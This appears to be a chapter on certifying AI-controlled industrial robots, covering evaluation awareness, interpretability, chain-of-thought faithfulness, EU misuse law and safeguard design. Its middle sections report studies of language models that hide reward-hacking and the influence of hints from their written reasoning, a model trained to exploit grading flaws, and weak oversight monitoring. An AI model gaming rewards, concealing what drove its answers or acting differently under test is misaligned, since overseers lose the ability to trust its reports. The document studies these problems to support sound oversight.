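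Contag and colleagues then wrote a program to search for Volkswagen's method. They ran it on about 900 firmware versions and found a potential defeat device, as regulators call such software, in more than 400 of them, spanning eight years. No regulator could have road-tested that many versions. But the program looked for a method the researchers already understood, so it could easily have missed a different one. The researchers might not have known to look for defeat devices without the road tests.

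An American court also held one of the engineers, James Liang, personally responsible. He had helped develop the software and pleaded guilty to conspiracy. In August 2017 a judge sentenced him to 40 months in prison and fined him $200,000.

Clean tests, however many, put a bound on the failure rate in real use only if the software can't distinguish the tests from real use. The Jetta's software detected laboratory tests, so the car could have passed 3,000 of them and still exceeded the emissions limit on every drive to work.

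With a learned model, this problem can arise even if nobody intends to cheat. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) gave models transcripts from tests and from real use and asked them to identify the tests. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. A model that recognises a test won't necessarily act differently in it, but a certifier can't assume that the planner will respond to "follow the woman in the blue jacket" the same way when it is typed in an empty test hall as when it is typed on a busy night shift.

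The remedy is the equivalent of a road test. The certifier can take requests and images from the robots' records and add new requests to a normal working day, with the consent of the site and of anyone she asks a robot to follow. She can then compare the results with those of the formal test. If the planner refused all 500 requests to follow someone in the hall but accepted 6 of 40 similar ones at the refinery, she should disregard the results from the hall.

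### Looking inside a learned model

Tests can mislead, but looking inside the planner is also difficult because it contains about 8 billion trained numbers. Reading one a second would take roughly 250 years and probably wouldn't explain how the planner handles the staircase. Toyota's programmers began each variable's name with letters that showed its type and where the program used it, but nobody labels the numbers in a learned model, and there is usually no single number for stairs. Each decision depends on a great many numbers, and each of those also affects many other decisions.

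Early researchers mostly tried to identify which parts of an input mattered, rather than examine the model's numbers. Their attribution methods score each word or area of an image by its influence on the output. In *"Why Should I Trust You?"*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) deliberately trained a bad classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies, using photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it. Their method highlighted the snow, and the number of students who trusted the classifier fell from 10 of 27 to 3 after they saw the highlighted areas.

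Two other well-known attribution methods did badly in a simple check. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced a trained model's numbers with random ones, which erased what it had learned. A highlighted image that explains that learning should then change drastically. Some methods passed, but these two produced nearly the same images as before because they were largely picking out edges in the photograph. If the robot company used such a method on the image from the blocked walkway, the method might highlight a trolley because of its sharp edges, even if the planner had ignored it. Replaying the image with the trolley edited out would better test whether the planner had used it.

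Cynthia Rudin thinks that for important decisions, engineers should build readable models instead of explaining opaque ones. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she points out that an explanation that matched the model perfectly would be equivalent to the model, so any simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases, and the person reading it doesn't know which. She also denies that readable models are generally less accurate. Her best-known example is a short list of rules about age, sex and criminal record that predicts rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use.

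Rudin's argument is convincing for the software that scores workers. If a formula based on missed leaks and repeat repairs works as well as a neural network, the company has little excuse for selling the network. The usual reply is that her best examples involve tables of meaningful facts. She has also helped to develop more readable models for images, but they classify pictures, which is far simpler than turning a typed request and a camera image into a route. A list of rules that could do the planner's job might also be too long for anyone to follow. The company could still make part of the decision readable by using the learned model to detect that something is blocking the walkway and a written rule to choose the detour. An investigator could then read why the robot took the stairs, but not why the model detected an obstruction.

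Kroll (2018), in *The fallacy of inscrutability*, rejects the idea that software is beyond understanding, arguing that people build systems for a purpose and can examine their design and results even when the internal mechanism is hard to follow. This is a fair point, and by this reasoning a company cannot use the planner's complexity to excuse a badly chosen task. The argument is less helpful to an investigator who needs to understand the mechanism.

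Interpretability researchers, who study what a model computes internally, have made progress on that question. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They identified patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable ideas and traced how these patterns affect one another. When they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a pattern for Texas helped produce the answer "Austin". When they replaced that pattern with the one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is much stronger evidence than a highlighted image, because they changed the suspected cause and observed the predicted effect.

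The method is still far from practical for routine inspection. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and tracing even a short prompt could take hours. An investigator might trace the one plan that sent a robot downstairs, though she might not find an explanation. She couldn't trace all 200,000 plans the fleet makes each day.

Interpretability can also help when the inspector doesn't know what is wrong. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model with a hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in the system that graded its answers, and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send prompts, failed. This supports giving certifiers more than prompt access.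 But the successful teams also searched the training data, so the experiment doesn't show that access to the internals alone would have been enough. They also knew there was something to find, which a certifier of the site robot would not.

### Whether a model's written reasoning can be trusted

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer. Anyone can read this reasoning, but it may not be faithful, meaning that it may not reflect what actually led to the answer.

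A model's explanation of how it reached an answer sometimes clearly doesn't match what it computed. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59, one part of the model estimated the rough size of the answer while another computed the last digit. When they asked how it had done the sum, its answer described carrying the one, the method taught in school. It had presumably learned that description from human texts.

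Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, measured how often models' written reasoning mentions something that influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with one, such as a remark that a professor favoured one answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had almost certainly influenced it, so the researchers checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%. In another experiment, they trained models on tasks with a loophole that earned reward for wrong answers. The models learned to use the loophole almost every time, but in most of the tasks they mentioned it in fewer than 2% of cases.

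Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, didn't plant any hints. They asked models pairs of reversed questions, such as whether one river is longer than another and then whether the second is longer than the first. Some models answered yes to both, or no to both, and gave a plausible argument each time. The researchers counted pairs where this happened systematically:

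| What the researchers measured | Model | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning left out a hint that had changed the answer | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 75% |
| | DeepSeek R1 | 61% |
| Plausible arguments for contradictory answers | GPT-4o mini | 13% |
| | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7% |
| | DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% |
| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with written reasoning | 0.04% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet has both the highest and the lowest rate in the table because the two experiments count different things. Chen and colleagues counted only cases where they knew that a hint had influenced the model's answer. Arcuschin and colleagues counted all their pairs of questions, and in most of these the model had no particular reason to go wrong. A figure such as "75% unfaithful" therefore means little without a description of the test. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages are weak evidence about a planner that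 the robot company buys today.

The evaluation group METR argued in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) that such results can make written reasoning look less useful than it is. A model can follow a simple hint without writing anything down, but when METR used hints that took several steps to work out, the models generally had to write out the steps. By this argument, the planner's notes are likely to be more informative about a complicated detour than about a slight preference for stairs.

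The company can measure this for its own planner. It could add a note to the site map saying that the supervisor prefers the stairs, then run the same 1,000 requests with and without the note. Suppose 80 more plans use the stairs when the note is present, and the planner's reasoning mentions the note in 20 of these. An investigator would then know that the map may have influenced a plan even if the reasoning doesn't mention it. She should still read the reasoning after an accident, because it may suggest something to test.

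### When outsiders review the maker's own evidence

Few outsiders can repeat all these examinations, so they often review the developer's account of the ones it carried out. In July 2026 Anthropic judged that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, which means pursuing aims their developers didn't intend. METR published its assessment that October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026).

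METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. It gave less weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training. It called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It also wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk, so a clean result from those methods may be weak evidence.

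A reviewer's reasons therefore matter as much as the conclusion. Suppose a certifier agrees that the site robots pose little danger as stalking tools, but only because their batteries run out after 90 minutes. Her conclusion would stop applying once the company fitted a bigger battery. The bigger battery would matter much less if she had relied on the planner's refusals.

METR also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version. These led it to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even if every sentence in the published report was true, a careful outsider who read only that report could have trusted the monitoring too much.

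Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold the examples, since details of weak monitoring could help someone exploit it. But a company that chooses what to publish can make its evidence look better than it is, even unintentionally. The robot company should therefore let its certifier see the withheld test failures and say publicly whether they made her more or less confident, even if she can't describe them. If it reserves the right to remove her statement, customers will learn about the withheld material only when it is reassuring.

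## Listing the ways a system could be misused

An investigator can replay a robot's records to learn why it took the stairs, but no records exist of how buyers will use a new robot. Someone at the company has to work out those uses before release and write them down.

The list for the site robot should include at least four cases. A maintenance crew disables the emergency stop because it keeps interrupting rounds. A manager films workers without telling them. A thief takes control of a robot remotely. A buyer mounts a weapon on the rail.

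### What the law requires

The AI Act's definition of reasonably foreseeable misuse includes use that may result from human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems (European Commission, *Article 3*). Suppose the refinery connects its own scheduling software to the robots, and the software orders extra rounds wherever a robot reports movement. The robots end up circling the canteen and photographing people at lunch. This counts as misuse even though nobody intended it, because it is outside the robots' intended purpose and the company could have foreseen it.

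Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks for as long as the system exists. The European Commission's *Article 9* page sets out the steps:

- (a) Identify and analyse the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights when people use the system for its intended purpose.
- (b) Estimate and evaluate the risks that may emerge in intended use and under reasonably foreseeable misuse.
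- (c) Evaluate other risks that appear in data gathered after release.
- (d) Adopt appropriate and targeted measures against the risks identified in step (a).

Under Article 9, providers probably have to reduce the risks of misuse as well as assess them. A provider could argue that it only has to assess them, because misuse first appears in step (b) and step (d) refers back only to step (a). But another paragraph of the article requires providers to eliminate or reduce the risks from all these steps through design, as far as technically feasible. Recital 65, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, also describes mitigation as covering foreseeable misuse.

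However, providers need to consider only risks that they can reasonably reduce through design or technical information. Article 9 requires testing that the system performs consistently for its intended purpose, but doesn't expressly require testing for misuse. Under Recital 65, providers should use the instructions to warn deployers about foreseeable misuse, but they don't have to train the system further to deal with it.

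Article 9 will apply directly to the company's software for scoring workers, but it will apply to the robot only through requirements that the Commission still has to write for machines. Until then, the robot company can rely on an older rule from machine safety. ISO 12100, the general standard on risk assessment for machines, defines foreseeable misuse as use the designer didn't intend but which can result from "readily predictable human behaviour", according to iTeh's preview of the 2010 edition. Electropedia's *reasonably foreseeable misuse* (2013) traces nearly the same wording to a 1999 guide for standards writers, and *Recital 65* uses the phrase again.

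The standard's examples include reflexes when something goes wrong, poor concentration, taking the line of least resistance and pressure to keep the machine running. These describe tired or hurried people at work, and none involves malice. ISO's draft revision has a clause devoted to this subject and to "unintended behaviour of the operator".

The EU's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), makes the rule binding from January 2027. Manufacturers must anticipate any reasonably foreseeable misuse when they design a machine and write its instructions, and they must design the machine to prevent abnormal use that would create a risk. The regulation states these duties more directly than Article 9, where readers have to piece together the duty to act on misuse from several paragraphs.

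### What counts as "reasonably" foreseeable

Lawyers and standards writers disagree about whether a maker has to foresee people breaking the law. *Basic elements for a common understanding of use conditions in standards* (2021), a guidance document from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, gives the narrowest answer. It limits foreseeable misuse to what could result from "lawful and readily predictable human behavior". This includes deliberately departing from the instructions, as long as the user acts in good faith. Knowingly unlawful use counts as "abuse", which manufacturers don't have to consider except in some areas, such as security.

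This limit is a problem because predictable behaviour, such as speeding on a motorway, is often unlawful. It causes trouble even for the classic misuse of machines, which is tampering with their protective devices. In 2006 the German accident insurers' federation, HVBG, estimated that people had tampered with about 37% of the protective devices on metalworking machines, at least temporarily. Such tampering is predictable, yet EU law forbids workers to disconnect or remove safety devices arbitrarily. A crew that disables the emergency stop to finish its round may therefore be acting unlawfully, even if in good faith. The limit still has some appeal, because standards writers need to stop somewhere and a criminal is a more obvious person to blame than a manufacturer. The guidance is also optional, and committees can adapt it to their products.

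EU legislators have also treated some deliberate wrongdoing as foreseeable. Under the Machinery Regulation, control systems must withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" that could lead to a hazardous situation. In its 2026 amendment to the AI Act, the EU banned AI systems that make non-consensual intimate images. If a system could foreseeably produce such images, its provider needs safeguards that account for foreseeable misuse. According to the recitals, this misuse includes circumventing the safeguards without significant technical changes.

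A defender of the narrow reading could reply that legislators wouldn't have mentioned malicious attempts separately if "misuse" already included them. That is a fair point about machines. It is less persuasive about the AI Act, whose definition of misuse doesn't mention lawfulness or good faith. The robot's four cases come out quite differently:

| Case | CEN and CENELEC's guidance | Machinery Regulation |
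|---|---|---|
| Crew disables the emergency stop | Unclear, because the crew means no harm but may be breaking the law | Covered: the stop must always be available, and protective devices must not be easy to bypass |
| Manager films workers covertly | Abuse, if he knows it is unlawful | Largely outside, because filming injures nobody |
| Thief takes remote control | Abuse, though security standards may deal with it | Covered, if the attempt is foreseeable and could create a hazard |
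| Buyer mounts a weapon | Depends on whether the buyer may lawfully do it | Covered, if the behaviour is readily predictable |

A weapon being attached to the robot is probably predictable enough. The British research councils have warned of it, and a video of a four-legged robot firing a gun circulated widely in 2022. The Machinery Regulation also requires that connecting another device to a machine not lead to a hazardous situation. Read literally, this would cover a gun plugged into the rail's power socket, but the rule appears under "protection against corruption", so its drafters were presumably thinking of data corruption.

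The covert filming is more worrying. The Machinery Regulation defines a hazard as a potential source of injury or damage to health, so a manufacturer could complete its risk assessment without mentioning privacy. Article 9 includes fundamental rights, but it doesn't apply directly to the robot. Data protection law still restricts what the manager may do with the footage. The company should put the manager on its list anyway, because a worker could lose her job over secret footage whichever regulation the designer followed.

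People also disagree about how hard a provider has to look. The Commission's 2021 proposal required providers to identify all foreseeable risks, and legislators later added "reasonably". One reading is that a company should keep searching as long as the harm another day of searching is likely to prevent outweighs the cost of that day. Teichmann, in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* (2026), favours a stricter test from safety regulation, "as low as reasonably practicable". Under that test, a company reduces a risk until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

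Teichmann applies the test to reducing risks, but it would also affect the search for them. Suppose a day's consultation with an expert on stalking costs €1,000 and the company expects it to prevent €800 of harm. If the company simply compares costs and benefits, it can skip the consultation. Under the stricter test, it should probably pay for it, because €1,000 is not grossly more than €800.

The company can't quantify a misuse it hasn't thought of, and once someone has been hurt, almost any misuse looks foreseeable. The company should therefore date its list and keep the entries it rejected, with its reasons for rejecting them, so that a court can judge what the company knew at the time.

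### Writing the list

The engineer should start by writing the intended purpose in one sentence that the sales team would accept. For the site robot, it might read, "The robot walks planned routes inside a fenced industrial site, photographing equipment and measuring gas, on the instructions of a trained supervisor, with payloads from the company's list." She can then describe how each part could be violated. The robot could leave the site, photograph people, take instructions from a stranger or carry something that isn't on the list. This takes about ten minutes and already covers misuse by a manager, misuse by a thief and use of the robot as a weapon.

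The company can't shorten the list of misuses by narrowing the robot's stated purpose. If the manual restricts the robot to dry floors, walking on wet ones becomes misuse, and this is certain to happen at an outdoor refinery.

Next, she lists everyone who comes near the robot. Its users include supervisors, maintenance crews, managers and the refinery's IT staff. Drivers, cleaners and neighbours are bystanders, and she lists them mainly because they are the people misuse would hurt. Possible adversaries include thieves, dismissed employees and whoever buys the robot second-hand. In *Using Abuse Case Models for Security Requirements Analysis*, McDermott and Fox (1999) suggested describing each harmful actor by resources, skills and objectives.

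A user can also be an adversary. A manager who uses the system to film his workers has a valid password, no technical skill and an ordinary job, so a company that considers only hackers will miss him.

She can now write the misuse cases. Sindre and Opdahl (2005), in *Eliciting security requirements with misuse cases*, add them to the diagrams that software engineers already draw of a system's ordinary uses. The misuses appear in black, with arrows to the ordinary uses they threaten and from the functions that would make them harder. Each one also gets a written description. The manager's might read:

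*A shift manager wants to know which fitters take long breaks. He has a supervisor's account. Four times a shift, he requests a leak inspection of the corridor outside the canteen, and he saves the photographs. The fitters see a robot doing its normal work. After three weeks he uses the photographs to dismiss one of them.*

Every request in this story is one the robot is supposed to accept, so a security test that looks for break-ins would find nothing wrong. The engineer can see from the description that the purpose of the request is the problem, and that the pattern of four visits a shift is the only visible sign of it. A line such as "risk of privacy violation" would have told her neither. The other cases can be shorter:

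| Who | Objective | Resources and skills | What happens | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maintenance crew | Finish the round on time | Hand tools, daily access | They cap the stop button because people keep brushing against it on narrow walkways | Nobody can stop a robot that has pinned a colleague |
| Thief | Learn when a store is unguarded | A stolen account, or the skill to break in | He watches through the cameras, then walks the robot away from the door | Burglary, or injury to a guard who surprises him |
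| Buyer | Threaten or shoot people from a distance | Money, a workshop, a weapon | He clamps the weapon to the rail and triggers it remotely | Death or serious injury |

The crew's case also involves a design fault, which the crew is only the first to notice. If people keep brushing against the button, the company put it in the wrong place.

#### Checking against a list of ethical hazards

The team should then compare its cases with an existing list, and the obvious choice is BS 8611, the British guide to ethical robot design. The 2016 edition, which the British Standards Institution revised in 2023, lists 20 ethical hazards in societal, application, commercial and environmental groups. They include loss of privacy, deception, loss of trust and loss of employment. These hazards can occur without injuring anyone, so the guide is a useful supplement to the Machinery Regulation.

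For each hazard, the team asks who might bring it about and how. Under deception, for example, an engineer might realise that a manager could falsely tell the fitters that the robot's cameras are off during breaks. This step works better after the team has written its first cases, because people who start with a checklist tend to stop when they have filled it in. The guide also describes harms rather than people, so it would be less useful for working out who might want to buy a walking robot for its rail.

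#### Tracing unsafe commands

Nancy Leveson, who co-wrote the analysis of the Therac-25 accidents, developed a method that depends less on imagination. It is called System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA. The analysts first agree on the losses they want to prevent. They draw the system as a set of controllers that send commands and receive feedback, including the people. Then they take each command and ask when it would be unsafe. There are four possibilities, shown here for the robot's stop command:

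- Someone needs the command and it doesn't come. A robot has pinned a fitter, and the crew has capped the button.
- The command comes when it is itself dangerous. Somebody halts a robot on a narrow staircase during an evacuation.
- It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order. A weak radio link delays the stop by four seconds.
- It ends too soon or lasts too long. A colleague releases the stop while the fitter's leg is still trapped.

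Finally, the analysts work out how each situation could arise, by accident or on purpose. William Young and Leveson have extended the method to security. Engineers in a meeting would probably never think of the blocked staircase, because the stop button is supposed to be the safe option.

The method can lead an engineer to consider a mounted weapon even if no one started out thinking of weapons. The robot has a command that triggers whatever is on its rail, which for a gas sampler means starting a pump. The engineer asks when that command would be unsafe with a person standing in front of the robot. With a pump, it hardly ever would be, so the engineer then has to ask which payloads would make it unsafe, and a gun is an obvious answer.

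With 30 commands, the team has 120 such questions to answer, which would take perhaps a few days. But the result depends on which losses the team chooses at the start. If it lists only injuries and damage to equipment, the command to take a photograph will look harmless in all four situations, and the team will overlook the manager.

#### Bringing in outsiders and testers

*Recital 65* recommends involving experts and external stakeholders "when relevant" in choosing measures. For a robot with cameras, they are relevant much earlier, when the company is listing possible misuses. A union representative will know what managers have already tried with door passes and vehicle trackers. Someone who advises victims of stalking can describe how people misuse ordinary devices. Charisi and colleagues point out that people in different regions disagree about what is ethical. If the company sells the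 robot abroad, it should ask someone there, because filming staff may seem like normal supervision in one country and outrageous in another.

The company should also hire testers to try to misuse the system. It might give two of them a robot on a test site, an ordinary supervisor's account and two days to find out when a particular colleague, who has agreed to take part, takes her breaks. They shouldn't see the company's list first, or they will mostly try what is on it. Learning that they can succeed in an hour by requesting inspections of the corridor is more useful than learning about an elaborate attack that works once.

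### How well people foresee misuse

Experts can work for years without noticing a serious way their work could be misused. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022) describes a small American company that used AI to look for new medicines. A Swiss government laboratory that works on protection against chemical weapons invited the company to a conference to discuss how such technology could be misused. "The thought had never previously struck us", the team wrote. Even their work on Ebola and neurotoxins had not made them concerned.

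The team then checked, and in under six hours its software had proposed 40,000 candidate molecules, including known chemical warfare agents. The team made none of them. For an engineer, the timing is more instructive than the number of molecules, which is what methodologists usually notice. The team already had all the knowledge it needed, and it found the answer in less than a day once an outsider had asked about misuse. One case can't show how often experts overlook misuse.

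In *"That's important, but..."*, Do, Pang and colleagues (2023) asked 20 computer science researchers whether and how they considered the unintended consequences of their work. Most thought this was important, but few did it. The main obstacles were that they had no formal process for it and that academia rewards quick publication. The sample was small, and people who volunteer for such an interview may care more about the subject than most. Engineers with delivery dates have a similar excuse, though their employers can remove it by scheduling time for the work.

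Having a process helps, but it is less clear which process works best. Opdahl and Sindre (2009) compared misuse cases with attack trees in two experiments, with 28 and 35 participants. An attack tree is a diagram that starts from an attacker's goal and branches into the ways of reaching it. Each participant used both methods on different tasks. They found more threats with attack trees, especially when they weren't given a diagram of the system's ordinary uses. This result is fairly credible because it went against a method the researchers had developed themselves. Participants liked the methods about equally. Their opinion of a method didn't predict how well they did with it, so a team's enthusiasm for its workshop is poor evidence that the workshop worked.

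Those experiments counted threats on paper. In *The Battle for New York*, Stevens, Votipka and colleagues (2018) trained 25 people at the city's cyber defence organisation to analyse threats systematically. A month later, 20 of them were using the method in their daily work. After 120 days, the defences they had designed had blocked 541 intrusion attempts. The study had no comparison group, so some of those attempts might have failed anyway. The staff were also defending against outsiders, which is closer to protecting the robot from a thief than from misuse by its manager.

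Other researchers have built tools that prompt developers with possible harms:

| Tool | What it does | Trial | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP (Pang, Santy and colleagues, 2024) | Collects undesirable consequences of technology from online articles | 15 computer science researchers, in two studies | They listed more consequences, of more kinds, than from memory or an online search |
| Farsight (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) | Shows news of related AI incidents, plus harms suggested by a language model, while someone builds an application | 42 people who build AI prototypes | They became better at identifying harms on their own afterwards |
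| AHA! (Buçinca, Pham and colleagues, 2023) | Writes short scenarios that crowd workers and a language model complete with harms | 4,113 harms for five uses of AI | People and model together gave more varied harms than either alone |
| RiskRAG (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) | Drafts a risk report from 450,000 published model descriptions and 600 real incidents | 50 developers, then 115 developers, designers and media professionals | Developers preferred it to the usual descriptions, and users chose models more carefully |

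RiskRAG also found that only 14% of the published descriptions mentioned risks, and that 96% of those had copied the text from a small set of others, so almost any prompt would be an improvement.

Language models can help with the more formal methods too. Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023) used ChatGPT to apply STPA to several systems, including an automatic emergency brake. It was too unreliable without human intervention, but with careful guidance it could do better than human experts. The models in all these studies are now several generations old, so a current one would probably write a longer and better list for the robot in a minute or two.

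A longer list is not necessarily a more accurate forecast. The trials of these tools measured how many harms people listed, how varied the harms were or whether participants liked the result. They didn't check whether the harms later happened, or whether people misused the products in ways that nobody had listed. The company should still ask a language model for misuses, preferably after its engineers have written their own cases, and check what the model leaves out. A model that avoids the subject of weapons could list 200 misuses of a walking robot without mentioning guns.

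### Signs of a bad list

Suppose four of the company's engineers list 12 ways the robot could be misused, such as overloading the rail, ignoring the battery warning, hosing the robot down, or leaving it out in the frost. The entries are all sensible, but they describe only careless people. The list leaves out the manager and the thief, and a warning light won't stop either of them.

The 12 entries also came from customer complaints about the company's previous robot. Complaints are good evidence of what people do, and CEN and CENELEC rightly tell standards writers to use past experience and accident reports. But the manager's victims don't know they have anything to complain about, and the first buyer to mount a weapon on the robot won't report it. Past frequency is a reasonable guide to how often crews will cap a stop button, but a poor guide to what a thief will do, because a thief will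 look for whichever weakness the company has left open.

The engineers may also have missed some misuses because they think alike. The company can roughly estimate how many by having a second group write its own list without seeing the first. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way, and software engineers have used the method to estimate how many faults a review has missed. The estimated total is the length of one list times the length of the other, divided by the number of entries they share. If one group lists 20 misuses, the other lists 15 and they share 10, the estimate is 30. Together they have found 25, so about five are missing. If they share only three, the estimate is 100, and they have found 32.

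The calculation usually makes the list look more complete than it is, because it wrongly assumes that the groups work independently and that every misuse is equally easy to think of. Two groups of engineers from the same office will share most of their entries because they think of the same things, such as the battery. The second group should therefore include the union representative, a site guard and someone who has never worked on a robot.

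## Choosing safeguards and deciding whether to release

After listing possible misuses, the robot company has to choose safeguards and then decide whether the remaining risk is low enough to ship 1,000 robots. A safeguard is a design feature, access rule or procedure that makes a misuse harder, rarer or less harmful. Machine designers have long had a rule for choosing safeguards. There is less agreement on how to decide whether to release a product, and much of the recent work on that decision concerns AI models.

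### Design first, warnings last

Designers of machines first try to remove a hazard. If they can't, they add protection, such as a guard around a blade, and use warnings for any danger that remains. Article 9 of the AI Act sets the same order for high-risk systems: design, then "mitigation and control measures" for risks that design can't eliminate, then information and, where appropriate, training. The residual risk left after these safeguards must be acceptable both for each hazard and for the system as a whole, so a provider could fail because of many small risks that each look tolerable.

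The maintenance crew caps the emergency stop because people brush against it. The company could print a warning beside the button. It could also program the robot not to start a shift until someone has pressed and released the stop, though the crew could put the cap on afterwards. The best option is to move the button to a spot where nobody brushes against it, because the crew would no longer have a reason to cap it.

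For the mounted weapon, the equivalent is to leave the payload rail off robots that don't need it. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 robots will only carry a gas sensor. The company could build the sensor into those 900 and fit a rail to the other 100. Somebody could still strap a gun to a robot without a rail, but the gun would have no firm mount, power supply or trigger signal. The company would have far fewer orders to check carefully, although the risk wouldn't fall by nine-tenths, because a buyer who wants to mount a weapon will ask for a rail.

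A warning is the weakest safeguard against misuse because it stops only users who don't already know what it says and would follow it. The shift manager who films the fitters' breaks already knows he shouldn't. Warnings are more useful against carelessness and for dangers that remain after other safeguards are in place, such as a robot's inability to see glass doors. They can also work if they reach the victim. If a light on the robot comes on whenever it saves a picture, the fitters outside the canteen may notice that it comes on four times a shift and wonder why.

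### What two safeguards leave over

The robot figures from here on are invented. Suppose managers use 2% of the robots for covert filming each year. With 1,000 robots, that is 20 incidents a year.

The company adds two safeguards. It trains the planner to refuse requests to film people, and it adds a filter that screens the wording of each request before it reaches the planner. In tests, each safeguard stops 80% of attempts, so 20% get through. If the safeguards fail independently, 20 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8 incidents a year remain. If everyone who defeats one also defeats the other, the second safeguard adds nothing, and 20 × 0.2 = 4 incidents a year remain.

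Here the answer is probably close to 4. Both safeguards depend on what the manager types, and he types a request for a leak inspection in the corridor outside the canteen. The company would do better to replace the filter with software that blurs people in the pictures supervisors see, and keep the originals encrypted for investigators. An innocent-sounding request would still get past the planner, but it wouldn't remove the blurring.

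Testers can measure how far two safeguards overlap by counting how many of the people who get past the first also get past the second. If half of the people who get past the first automatically get past the second, and the second stops 80% of the rest, that leaves 4 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 2.4 incidents a year. This is three times the number the company would have expected from multiplying the test results.

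Mounted weapons are much rarer. Suppose the chance is 1 in 10,000 per robot per year:

| | Covert filming | Mounted weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Chance per robot per year | 2% | 0.01% |
| Expected incidents a year | 20 | 0.1 |
| After two independent safeguards against filming | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Chance of a year without any, before safeguards | Practically nil | About 90% |

If the team ranks misuses by frequency, filming comes first by a factor of 200. After the company adds the safeguards, filming still leads by a factor of eight, so the team would go back to working on it and nobody would look at the rail. The chance of at least one armed robot over a five-year life is about 39%, but the first year will probably pass without one, which could easily look like proof that the problem is imaginary.

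*Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), draft guidance from the US standards agency NIST, defines risk as a combination of how probable a harm is and how large it would be. Suppose one mounted weapon in 25 eventually kills someone, which makes 0.004 deaths a year. At the start, the weapon is the bigger risk only if a death is worse than 5,000 episodes of covert filming. People could reasonably disagree about that, since some of the episodes lead to a fitter losing his job. Once filming is down to 0.8 incidents a year, the threshold falls to 200 episodes, and few people would hesitate to call the weapon the bigger risk.

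The 1 in 10,000 figure is a guess, and the true one could easily be ten times higher. NIST suggests leaving a margin of safety between the risk a developer has estimated and the risk it anticipates in real use. It suggests a larger margin for harms that are severe or uncertain, and harms from weapons are both.

NIST also tells developers to estimate the marginal risk, which is what their system adds to the risk from tools people already have. A manager could film the fitters with his phone, but they would notice, so the robot adds nearly all of the risk of secret filming. Some buyers who want an armed robot would use another maker's, so the company adds less of that risk than the table shows. It is fair for the company to lower its estimate for this reason, but not to zero, because some determined buyers may have no alternative.

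### Locks, software, contracts and vetting

For a robot, the available safeguards differ mostly in whom they stop and how long they last:

| Kind | Example | Whom it stops | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | A connector that powers only approved payloads | Most people without a workshop, including later owners | A skilled person rebuilds it, and the company can't correct a bad design without recalling robots |
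| Software | A planner that refuses to follow people | Users with ordinary accounts | Users reword the request or install other software |
| Contractual | A ban on weapons in the terms of sale | Customers with something to lose | It doesn't bind a thief, and the company has to discover the breach |
| Access | Checks on buyers, and a personal account for each supervisor | Strangers and suspicious buyers | The misuser is someone the company or site trusts |

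The contract is a weaker safeguard against the manager than it appears, because it is between the company and the refinery, and the fitters who need protection are not party to it. If the refinery likes knowing who takes long breaks, it won't report its own manager. Checking buyers doesn't help either, because the refinery is respectable. Software, particularly blurring, is therefore the main safeguard against covert filming.

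The weapon case is almost the reverse. A check on buyers could stop the security contractor before he buys the robot, especially if he asks about recoil. The contract would let the company cut off his software updates and spare parts. But of these safeguards, only the connector would still work after he resold the robot to someone unknown to the company.

Software safeguards also work only if the user can't replace the software. *Ethical issues arise in the use of AI*, from the trade fair embedded world, gives the example of a drone with collision avoidance that someone could reprogram "with a little effort" for military purposes, and raises the question of whether engineers must block unauthorised code. They probably must if the robot can carry a weapon. The usual method is to have the robot run only programs that carry the company's digital signature. But then a refinery can't write its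 own tool for reading an unusual gauge, and nobody can sign a software fix if the company goes bankrupt. The company could let owners run their own programs in a separate part of the computer that can read the sensors but can't control the legs or the rail's power.

### The robot makers' pledge

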